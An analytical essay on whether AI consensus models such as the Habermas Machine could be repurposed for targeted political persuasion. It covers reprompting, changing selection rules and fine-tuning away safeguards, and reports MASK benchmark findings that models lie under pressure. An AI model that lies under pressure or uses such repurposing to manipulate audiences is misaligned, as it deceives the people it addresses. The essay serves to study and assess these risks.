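# Retraining or Prompting AI Consensus Models for Targeted Persuasion

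## Consensus models and the worry that they can be turned to persuasion

A consensus model is a language-model system that writes statements meant to win endorsement from people with differing opinions. Researchers have built such systems to help groups deliberate, and some public bodies now use related tools to consult residents. The worry is that a system that can take in people's opinions and write something they will accept could also help someone who wants to change those opinions.

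A consensus model is designed to turn people's differing views into one statement that most of them can accept. At the AI company DeepMind, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built the first large one. Their paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, includes an example about speed limits. One participant saw no need to change the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted slower roads because of pollution, fuel and deaths. A third found the limits mostly fine and liked the reductions around schools and parks. The model's draft left the limits alone and proposed stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians. It also included some of the second participant's reasons, saying that people should learn more about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

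Suppose a campaign for lower limits now wants to use the same system to win over undecided residents. The campaign already knows which answer it wants and needs a message for that audience. It could give the system new instructions, change how the system chooses among its drafts so that only undecided residents' reactions count, or train the model further on messages that had changed people's minds. Each of these methods repurposes the system by applying its existing skills to a new goal.

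Consultations of roughly this kind already exist. In 2025 the technology office of Washington, D.C. used a platform called Deliberation.io to ask the public, "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" According to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, participants answered anonymously, voted on one another's comments and took follow-up questions. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes an AI moderator that generates a consensus statement and the questions for the next round. In London, Camden Council (2025) announced that it would use AI to gather the views of thousands of residents on adult social care. Washington's chief technology officer told StateScoop that the city had entered its consultation without "a predetermined outcome",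 which a campaign has by definition.

### Models, training and access

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a general predictor of text that has no particular task yet.

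Developers can give a language model a task by prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. It can include an instruction, a few worked examples and, for a consensus model, the participants' opinions. A new prompt changes the model's behaviour at once, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Bakker and colleagues used both methods. They first prompted Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion weights, to draft consensus statements. Participants rated the drafts, and the researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on those that had scored high for quality.

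They also trained a reward model, which is a model that scores text by a predicted human response. Theirs takes a question, one person's written opinion and a draft statement, and estimates how likely that person is to agree with the draft. It is a personalised reward model because the score depends on the person's own words. The researchers trained it on pairs of drafts, labelled by which one each participant had rated higher. The finished system generates 16 drafts, scores each for every member of the group, combines the scores and puts forward the draft with the best result. Generating several texts and using the best-scoring one is called reranking. The researchers paid participants about £15 an hour on average and put the total cost of the study at roughly £46,000, far less than the cost of pretraining a leading model.

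A consensus model need not be specially trained. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the Habermas Machine, a later system from the same research line that drafts group statements and chooses among them by a simulated election. They note that such a system could also be built from prompted general chatbots, with some benefits and drawbacks. In that case, a persuader may be repurposing little more than instructions and a selection rule wrapped around a commercial model.

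How much someone can change a model depends on their access to it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through an interface that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Such a model is hosted, meaning it runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter requests and replies, and outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the developer lets them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it without the developer's permission.

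A deployed system usually combines a model with other parts, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. A person who controls a consultation platform may be able to rewrite its prompt and selection rule even without access to the weights.

### The warning of 2022

Bakker and colleagues, who built the first large consensus model, raised the possibility of misuse in a passage headed "Misuse for persuasion". They wrote that they had not trained the model to adopt a position or to persuade anyone of a political view, but warned that people could use language models for persuasion in political discourse, the media and advertising. They added that a system capable of persuading could learn to argue in a manipulative or coercive way, and that research on the topic should include measures against this.

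The warning is short and applies to language models in general. It includes no claim that a consensus model is easier to turn to persuasion than any other model, and the study contains no test of the point. The accompanying assurance, that developers did not train the model to persuade, describes only its training. It leaves open whether anything in the model or around it would hinder someone who asked it to persuade.

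Some of the same researchers wrote about this again in 2026. Tessler and colleagues call the role of systems like the Habermas Machine "highly customizable" and list other jobs they could do, such as asking participants clarifying questions and proposing plans of action that nobody in the group had suggested. In the same paragraph, they say the systems should support discussion and not manipulate participants into agreement, which is a norm for how people ought to use the technology. They also warn that interactions that build rapport, such as one-to-one coaching before a group meets, carry added risks of manipulation.

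### The argument

Put as an argument, the worry has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Finding agreement and persuading draw on common skills.
2. A persuader can cheaply remove whatever keeps a consensus model from persuading.
3. The resulting system would move a chosen audience more than the tools the persuader already has.

Therefore, consensus models add to the risk of targeted persuasion.

The argument concludes that the existence of consensus models makes matters worse than they would otherwise be. The fact that language models can persuade isn't enough to show this. All three premises have to hold for the same system and the same persuader. A premise can hold for one persuader and fail for another, because the operator of a platform, a campaign that buys access to it, and a stranger with a downloaded model have different kinds of access.

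The first premise has some theory behind it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, held that people come to cooperate by building shared knowledge, trust and mutual understanding. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, applied that idea to persuasion. They gave three language models posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where users invite others to change their opinion and mark the replies that succeed, and told each model it had one chance to change the writer's view. They then used classifiers to look for nine social signals in the replies, such as conveying knowledge, trust or similarity. Nearly every reply from the models signalled trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Crowdworkers compared these replies with human ones that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases judged the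 model's reply more likely to do so.

That is suggestive, since a good mediator also shows people that they have been understood. But the crowdworkers were guessing about someone else's mind, and the models (Llama 2, an early Mistral model and GPT-3.5) are old. Trust was also the second rarest signal in the human replies that had succeeded, and it was knowledge and similarity that distinguished those replies from human comments in general. Sounding understanding may be less closely connected to changing a mind than the crowdworkers supposed.

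The argument depends on whether the skills that make a consensus model good at its own job also help with persuasion. Both tasks clearly need fluent prose and some grasp of what a reader thinks, but any capable language model supplies those. The more specialized skills would not help if a consensus model has mainly learned to find wording that fits opinions people already hold, and if that ability does nothing to shift them. A direct test would give the same persuasive task to a consensus model and to the general model it was built from, and see whether the consensus model changed people's opinions more.

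Whether the second premise holds depends largely on what the restraint is. It might be refusal, where the model declines to argue for one side. In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) instructed hosted commercial models to persuade people about immigration or the minimum wage, and the models agreed in every conversation. The restraint might instead be an honesty constraint, meaning an instruction, a trained disposition or an outside check that keeps a system from asserting falsehoods or creating false impressions. Such a constraint would still bind a model that was willing to argue a case. Or the operator may have asked only for consensus so far, in which case there is no restraint to remove.

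Evidence on open-weight models gives the premise some support in cases where developers have trained a restraint into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that these models' safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models, and that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make such models resistant to misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper-resistant open-weight models as a research goal and reports one promising result. A model whose developers had filtered text on biological hazards out of its pretraining data was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models protected by baseline methods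 applied after pretraining. Developers would probably struggle to filter out persuasion in the same way, because it appears throughout ordinary argument, advertising, journalism and fiction.

The second premise would be false if a restraint survived any retraining a campaign could afford, or if removing it damaged the skills that made the model worth taking. It would also be false if the restraint sat where the persuader could not reach it, as a check on a hosted system does for an ordinary customer. Bakker and colleagues describe one advantage of reranking as letting an operator change the selection rule after training, altering how the system weighs the members of a group. That change costs almost nothing, but the reward model still predicts agreement with a statement. A persuader who wanted to predict changes of opinion would need data on people's opinions before and after they read a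 message.

The third premise compares consensus models with other persuasion tools, and those tools have improved. Researchers measure a persuasive effect as the difference in average attitude between people who saw a message or held a conversation and a control group who did not. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found an effect of about 20 percentage points for conversations with ordinary commercial models, against 13.5 for a campaign video. A fair comparison for a repurposed consensus model should therefore now include a general chatbot instructed to persuade, as well as leaflets and television spots. A campaign can already use such a chatbot without using a consensus model at all.

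The consensus model might also offer an estimate of how a particular person will react to a particular text. That could help with tailoring, which means writing a message to fit what is known about its recipient, and with microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose which message each person or small group sees. The premise is false if messages produced this way persuade people no more than a general chatbot does. It could also fail if people never read the messages, however well a reward model predicted their response. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and compares the cost of taking a voter through both with the cost of standard campaigning. Residents who answer a council's consultation have chosen to take part, but the undecided voters a campaign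 wants to reach have not.

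## How a consensus model produces and selects a statement

Repurposing a consensus model requires knowing what each part of it does. DeepMind researchers published two versions of a design that combines a drafting model, a reward model and a selection rule, the first in 2022 and the second, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Both run on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and are old by the standards of the field. They still matter because the researchers described the training in detail and tested the results on thousands of people.

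### The system of 2022

The process begins with written opinions. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 UK residents online, put them in groups of four or five and gave them political questions, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Each participant rated a position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), then had five minutes to write their opinion privately in 10 to 200 words. The researchers disabled pasting so that participants would write their own views.

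The system places the question and the opinions in a prompt about a citizens' jury. The prompt ends where the jury's consensus view should start, and the language model continues from there. It does this 16 times, with the opinions in a new random order each time, which makes the drafts more varied and reduces any advantage from being listed first. When the researchers chose earlier drafts for fine-tuning, they required a quality rating above 5 out of 7 but ignored agreement, because they wanted the drafts to keep taking different stances. The drafting model was therefore not directly trained to win agreement.

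The personalised reward model performs that task with no information about a person beyond their written opinion. To train it, the researchers had each participant rate six drafts, some of which the system had written without seeing that participant's opinion. They dropped any pair of drafts whose ratings differed by a point or less, and excluded about a third of the participants because their first and second ratings of the same drafts were too inconsistent. This left 10,434 pairs.

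The chosen statement can be very close to what a participant has already said. In one example, which the researchers picked at random from the questions that had divided a group, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. One of them wrote that many people were struggling to buy a home and that help should go only to those in work, adding, "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." The system's statement began "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices" and then repeated that person's paragraph almost word for word, including the "I". Another member of the group had opposed any subsidy. The ability to find a group's most acceptable view is useful to a mediator, but less useful to a persuader whose preferred view nobody in the group holds.

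### Turning many scores into one choice

With 16 drafts and five people, the reward model produces 80 scores, and the system needs a rule for combining them. Economists call a rule that turns individual utilities into a single figure for the group a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

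W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), for α = 1

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. The formula gives the ordinary mean when α is 0 (the utilitarian case) and the geometric mean when α is 1 (the Bernoulli–Nash case). As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group. This is called the Rawlsian case, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.

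Suppose the reward model has scored two statements for three people. The scores are invented.

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean selects A, because two people's enthusiasm outweighs the third's dislike. The geometric mean and the minimum both select B. The choice switches at an α of about 0.5. An operator could also use a rule outside this family that counts only one person's score. If person 3 were the undecided resident a campaign cared about, that rule would select B.

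When Bakker and colleagues tested different rules on real groups, however, they found no reliable difference. They had the same system select statements by the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules, and expected each rule's choices to do best by its own measure, but none did. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the utilitarian choices, contrary to expectation, did better by the Rawlsian measure than the Rawlsian choices did. The researchers suggest that the statements with the highest average also tended to please the least satisfied member.

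The reward model's training may be another reason. It learned only from comparisons between drafts that the same person had rated, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not change its predictions of that person's preferences. Such a constant does not affect which draft has the highest mean score, but it can change whose score is the lowest. A persuader who changes the selection rule may therefore not get the intended effect, at least when the change is as mild as switching to another rule in this family.

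### What the tests of 2022 found

In the main test, 530 people in groups of five discussed new questions on topics that the training had covered, and 267 people in groups of four discussed topics that it had not. They rated statements from four systems, in random order:

- the full system, with the utilitarian rule;
- the fine-tuned drafting model alone, producing one draft with no selection;
- Chinchilla with a prompt that included three worked examples;
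- Chinchilla with a prompt and no examples.

For each pair of systems, the researchers counted how often a group's average agreement was higher with one than with the other, excluding ties. The full system beat both prompted versions more than 70% of the time, and did about as well on the unfamiliar topics. In a separate test, participants compared the full system's statements with opinions that other members of their group had written, and preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the people who wrote the opinions were giving their own views, not looking for common ground.

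The second system in the list is an ablation, a version with the selection step removed to test how much the results depend on it. In the researchers' regression, selection raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on unfamiliar ones (coefficients of 0.12 and 0.26). Fine-tuning the drafting model had a larger effect, raising the odds by about 49% on familiar topics and 42% on unfamiliar ones compared with prompting by example.

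Selection seems to matter more when the aim is unanimous agreement. When Bakker and colleagues looked at questions that had initially split a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with a statement from the full system in 40.8% of rounds. Without selection, the figure was 31.9%, about the same as for the two prompted versions (31.6% and 33.8%). The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap slightly, but the pattern is plausible, since a drafting model with no training in agreement can improve a statement without making it acceptable to every member.

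One of the paper's examples shows how selection can change the result. Three of four participants opposed a ban on smoking at home. Used alone, the drafting model produced a statement proposing a ban in homes with children. One person agreed, one disagreed and two were neutral. The full system's statement largely reflected the majority's position, supporting a ban in public places but not at home. Three people agreed, two of them strongly, and the only supporter of a complete ban somewhat disagreed.

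Model size mattered less than might be expected. In a further experiment with 224 people, the researchers used the data they had already collected to train a version with 1.4 billion weights, a fiftieth as many as the original. It beat the prompted 70-billion-weight model about three times in four and lost to the full-size system 59% of the time. The small model benefited from learning from drafts the large one had written, but the result still suggests that much of the system's skill comes from the human ratings. Someone training it for another purpose would have to replace those ratings.

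### The exclusion test

People might have liked the statements just because they were sensible and well written. The full system received more ratings of "excellent quality" than the others, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly why people preferred it. To test whether the system was responding to the particular group, they used statements it had generated from only three or four of a group's five opinions. Participants did not know whose opinion was missing.

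People whose opinions were not given to the system agreed with its statements less than people whose opinions were, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the quality of the writing only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the system fits its text to the people whose views it has. The effect is modest, about half a step on a scale where one step separates "somewhat disagree" from "neutral". It also depends on having those views in writing, and a campaign seldom has them from the voters it wants to reach.

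### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), describes a successor with the same basic design. The drafting model is again a fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion weights, but the reward model is a smaller version with 1.4 billion. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups. The system generated 16 drafts at a time in these experiments, though a 2026 description by Tessler and colleagues gives 32 as an example. The main changes were a new way of combining the predictions and an added round of criticism.

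The researchers trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If a person's scores for drafts x and y are r(x) and r(y), the probability that the person prefers x is 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if x scores one point higher. The Habermas Machine uses the scores only to rank the drafts for each person. Each predicted ranking serves as a ballot in a simulated election.

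In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for preferring rankings to welfare scores. Adding up scores assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly, which is questionable. It may also reward people who exaggerate. In the example above, A beats B by 16 points to 15. Suppose person 3 writes a more extreme opinion, and the reward model's predictions for that person move to 1 for A and 6 for B. B now wins by 16 to 15. With rankings, A wins by two votes to one in both cases, because person 3 already ranked B above A and exaggerating doesn't change that order. The drawback is that rankings ignore how much person 3 dislikes A.

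Rankings have their own problem when several drafts are nearly the same, as drafts from one model often are. Suppose three people in a group of five prefer a compromise to a rival statement, and the model has drafted the compromise in three slightly different wordings. If each of the three ranks a different wording first, a count of first choices gives each wording one vote and the rival two. The rival wins, even though a majority prefers every version of the compromise. Scores avoid this problem because each draft's score doesn't depend on the other drafts.

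The Habermas Machine avoids vote splitting by using the Schulze method, a voting rule with a property called independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of a statement does not split its support. The method compares the drafts two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. If one draft beats all the others, it wins. Sometimes the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then looks at chains of victories, measures each chain by its narrowest victory, and prefers the draft with the stronger chain. In the example, every wording of the compromise beats the rival by three votes to two, so one of those wordings wins.

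The system repeats the whole procedure to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft and select revised statements, and the group votes on these. Finally, each participant chooses between the first winner and the revised winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never speak to one another.

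### How it compared with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, 439 participants in all, and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critique stage. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

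That is a narrow win over people who were trained and paid but were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, with an average of 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but the researchers controlled for it and still found that participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

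The critiques helped the system write statements that people preferred. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it merely because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Participants ranked statements from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques lower than statements from the version that had.

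Critiques also gave the minority more weight in the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues converted the opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and placed each one on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Groups also ended up less divided on the issues, although the researchers had trained the system only to win endorsement for its statements.

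According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, ablations in the 2024 experiments showed that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the voting rule together, contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. This gives selection a larger role than it had in the 2022 results, where fine-tuning the drafting model had the larger effect on average agreement. In both sets of results, selection added to what good drafting achieved alone. The fine-tuned system also appeared to outperform a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general model.

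### What newer systems do differently

More recent systems can work without special training. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. When a new question comes up, the agent can use those notes to write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the statements that other agents have proposed, even while the user is away. The Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine, but a general commercial model, guided by instructions and the notes, predicts the rankings in place of a separate reward model.

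The deliberation also has no fixed rounds. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. However, of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it.

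Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. One judge found the site's statements more representative than those from a single prompt in 62% of clear verdicts, and the other in 93%. A prompt that asked for a specific proposal produced the most practical statements. The judges disagreed sharply on whether these represented the participants, with one preferring them to the ordinary prompt's statements in 26% of verdicts and the other in 87%. No people rated the statements, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the 2022 and 2024 experiments.

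How well an agent's opinion reflects its user's views is also uncertain. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity score 0.75) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.65). In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own leanings on a topic instead of the user's, though they could not rule out other explanations. A persuader who relied on a general model and a file of notes to predict how a particular person would respond could have the same problem.

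## What an honesty constraint is and whether consensus models have one

The Habermas Machine and its 2022 predecessor learned from participants' ratings which statements people endorse, whether or not those statements are true. This matters for the argument's second premise, which assumes that something keeps a consensus model from persuading and that a persuader could easily remove it. Honesty is an obvious candidate, but the word has several meanings, and a system can be honest in one sense but not in others.

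### Five meanings of honesty

Suppose a council uses a consensus model to write a statement of residents' views on speed limits. The table lists five properties the statement might lack, with an invented example of each failure.

| Property | What to compare or check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The statement and the world | The statement gives a wrong figure for road deaths, copied from a resident |
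| Not asserting what the model holds false | The statement and the model's answer to a neutral question | The statement gives a wrong figure that residents like, though the model gives the right one when someone simply asks |
| Faithful report | The statement and the opinions that people submitted | The statement attributes support for lower limits to residents who opposed them |
| Not creating false impressions | What a reader comes to believe and the world | The statement mentions the one year in which deaths rose and omits five in which they fell |
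| Not manipulating | Whether the text moves readers by giving them reasons or by getting round their judgement | The statement plays on a bereaved reader's grief to keep them from weighing the proposal |

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated the first two properties with three definitions:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
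- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods, and a dishonest one with false beliefs may say something true by accident. Evans and colleagues would require AI systems to be truthful, partly because it may be impossible to establish what a system believes. In practice they would penalise negligent falsehoods, which are statements that a current system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They also saw that a developer could get around a standard of honesty alone by training a system to believe a falsehood, since its statements would then match its beliefs.

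*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a lie. Each of 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers also ask the model about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model identifies the claim in each reply, and the researchers count a lie when the claim made under pressure contradicts the tested model's belief.

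The method seems to work reasonably well. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. When they later asked GPT-4o about its replies in a way meant to remove the pressure, its answers about whether it had lied agreed with theirs in 83.6% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer from this that honesty depends on design decisions and fine-tuning as well as capability. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores can't be used to judge current models, but the results show why honesty has to be tested separately from accuracy.

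MASK does not cover the other three properties. It excludes lies of omission, and it also excludes questions on which people widely disagree, which are the questions a consensus model mostly works on. Faithful report matters especially to a mediator. A statement that faithfully reports the residents' views can be false if they are misinformed, and it is also possible to misrepresent their views in a statement that is accurate about roads.

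Broad truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues use the term, requires a system to avoid misleading people with true statements and to be clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. They left these requirements out of their proposed standard because vague rules are hard to enforce. It covers only falsehoods and almost never requires a system to volunteer information.

Manipulation has no settled definition, and the table gives only a working one. An honesty constraint can cover the first four properties, since misreporting a group is a falsehood. It does not rule out manipulation, because an appeal to grief can manipulate someone without saying anything untrue or leaving a false impression.

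### Why refusal is different

A model's refusal to answer is no evidence of how honest its answer would have been. Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, a system that states nothing is perfectly truthful and perfectly honest. MASK doesn't penalize evasion or refusal either, because it scores models only on the proportion of examples in which they lie. Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. But no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief in at least 27%.

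A campaign cannot get a persuasive message from a model that refuses to write one, but an honesty constraint is an obstacle only if the campaign wants a false or misleading message. The commercial models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested never refused to persuade, but this does not show whether their arguments were true.

### Where a constraint can sit

The simplest honesty constraint is an instruction in the prompt. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful before each pressure prompt, and the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models rose by 12.2% and 8.8%. The models still lied often, and whoever writes the prompt can delete the instruction.

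Developers can instead train honesty into the weights. In a second experiment on the same two models, the researchers compared each model's internal activity under honest and dishonest versions of a prompt, then trained a small set of added weights to push that activity toward the honest pattern. Scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. A persuader can't remove a trained disposition by editing the prompt, though someone who can fine-tune the model may be able to train it away.

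A consensus model also has a selection rule, which could discard drafts that fail a factual check or score drafts for truth as well as agreement. A rule that doesn't account for truth can weaken an honesty constraint elsewhere in the system. Suppose a drafting model independently puts a falsehood into 5% of its drafts, and the reward model always scores drafts with a falsehood above those without one. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one contains a falsehood is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so the system would put forward a falsehood more than half the time. No real reward model would be so consistent, but any tendency to score pleasing falsehoods higher raises the rate above 5%.

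Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A false consensus statement selected for its predicted agreement comes close to meeting it, though the group may benefit rather than the system's operator.

Other constraints are outside the model, such as fact-checkers, filters on a hosted service and readers who can object. Evans and colleagues proposed certification bodies to assess whole systems and adjudication bodies to rule on disputed statements. In a deliberation, the participants do some of this checking, because each of them knows what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that checking becomes harder as groups grow. With 1,000 opinions, it is hard to tell whether a statement rests on opinions that the model made up. They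 suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining ten tables at a time, so that people can inspect the statements at every level.

A system with several parts can produce a false statement even if no part was dishonest, in the sense of contradicting its own beliefs. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. In a consensus model, the drafting model may repeat a resident's error, while the reward model only predicts agreement and the voting rule only counts votes. Evans and colleagues would allow the company that built most of the system to be held accountable if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

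### What restrained the published models

Bakker and colleagues did not fine-tune their 2022 model specifically for factual accuracy. They reviewed its statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but warned that some could be misleading or false. They contrasted their work with research on models that support their claims by citing sources people generally accept as truthful. A consensus statement gets its authority from the group's opinions instead.

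Both published systems began as Chinchilla, a model pretrained to predict text, not a finished assistant. Such models reproduce what people write, including their errors. For example, Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3 would repeat the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Fine-tuning on statements that participants rated highly may have reduced obvious errors, but participants could mark down only the errors they noticed.

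Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine can't check facts, and that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead it to write an ill-informed or harmful statement. They compare this with other democratic processes, which also depend on what citizens contribute. However, citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, and the researchers' online assembly of 200 UK residents left that phase out. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues described the gap as deliberate, since the original design put combining opinions fairly ahead of judging their substance.

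The systems did better at reporting opinions faithfully. The 2022 exclusion test showed that statements depended on the opinions the system had received. In 2024, 96% of the Habermas Machine's statements took a position within the range of the group's opinions. This faithfulness came from the training objective, not from a rule against misreporting. People tend to endorse statements that resemble what they already think, so training for endorsement keeps the text close to their views. A different objective could remove that pressure.

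The experimental setting added further restraints. The researchers vetted the questions to avoid provoking extreme or offensive answers. In the 2024 experiments, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticise and vote on them. They almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This is only weak evidence against manipulation, since people may not notice it.

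None of these restraints is in the weights. A campaign that took over the system would choose its own questions and audience, and that audience would not have written the opinions the text is based on. The campaign would have little trained honesty to remove, so its main task would be to replace the objective.

HABERMOLT and other consensus models built by prompting commercial assistants, by contrast, should inherit at least some of whatever honesty the developer trained into the assistant, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. This is inferred rather than measured, and the inherited honesty may be patchy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the MASK benchmark, including a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A consensus model has a similar task when its participants are misinformed.

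The phrase "fine-tuning away honesty" therefore applies only when a consensus model is built on an assistant trained to be honest, and a persuader can fine-tune the model and wants to make false or misleading claims.

### Cases that divide the definitions

Everyone could endorse a statement that road safety matters and that speed limits should suit local conditions, and nothing in it is false. Under MASK's rules, it would count as evasive rather than as a lie because it is non-committal. But if the council published it as the result of a consultation, readers might think that residents had settled something about speed limits. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. Such statements could be uninformative, even though the same objective kept statements faithful in small groups.

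A true but one-sided summary is more clearly misleading. A summary could accurately report what residents wrote but include only those who want lower limits. It would pass the narrow standard of Evans and colleagues because it contains no falsehood, but it would fail as a report of the whole group. To expose such omissions when a system is otherwise truthful, Evans and colleagues suggest asking it whether a trusted third party would judge its statement misleading, which residents can do with a chatbot but not with a leaflet.

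Group statements can also hide disagreement. The 2022 speed-limit statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," although two of the three participants had written that they wanted at least some limits lowered. The sentence was inaccurate as a report of what they had written but legitimate as a proposal, because the participants could still accept or reject it. Whether "we believe" was true depended on their answer.

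Divided groups often failed to accept proposed consensus statements unanimously, and Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a statement as unanimous when it was not. Even a unanimous vote may not justify saying that the group believes the statement, because Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily personally believing it. They also describe a more careful form of statement, which reports that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. But no constraint inside the model can stop an official from publishing that statement under the headline "Residents agree".

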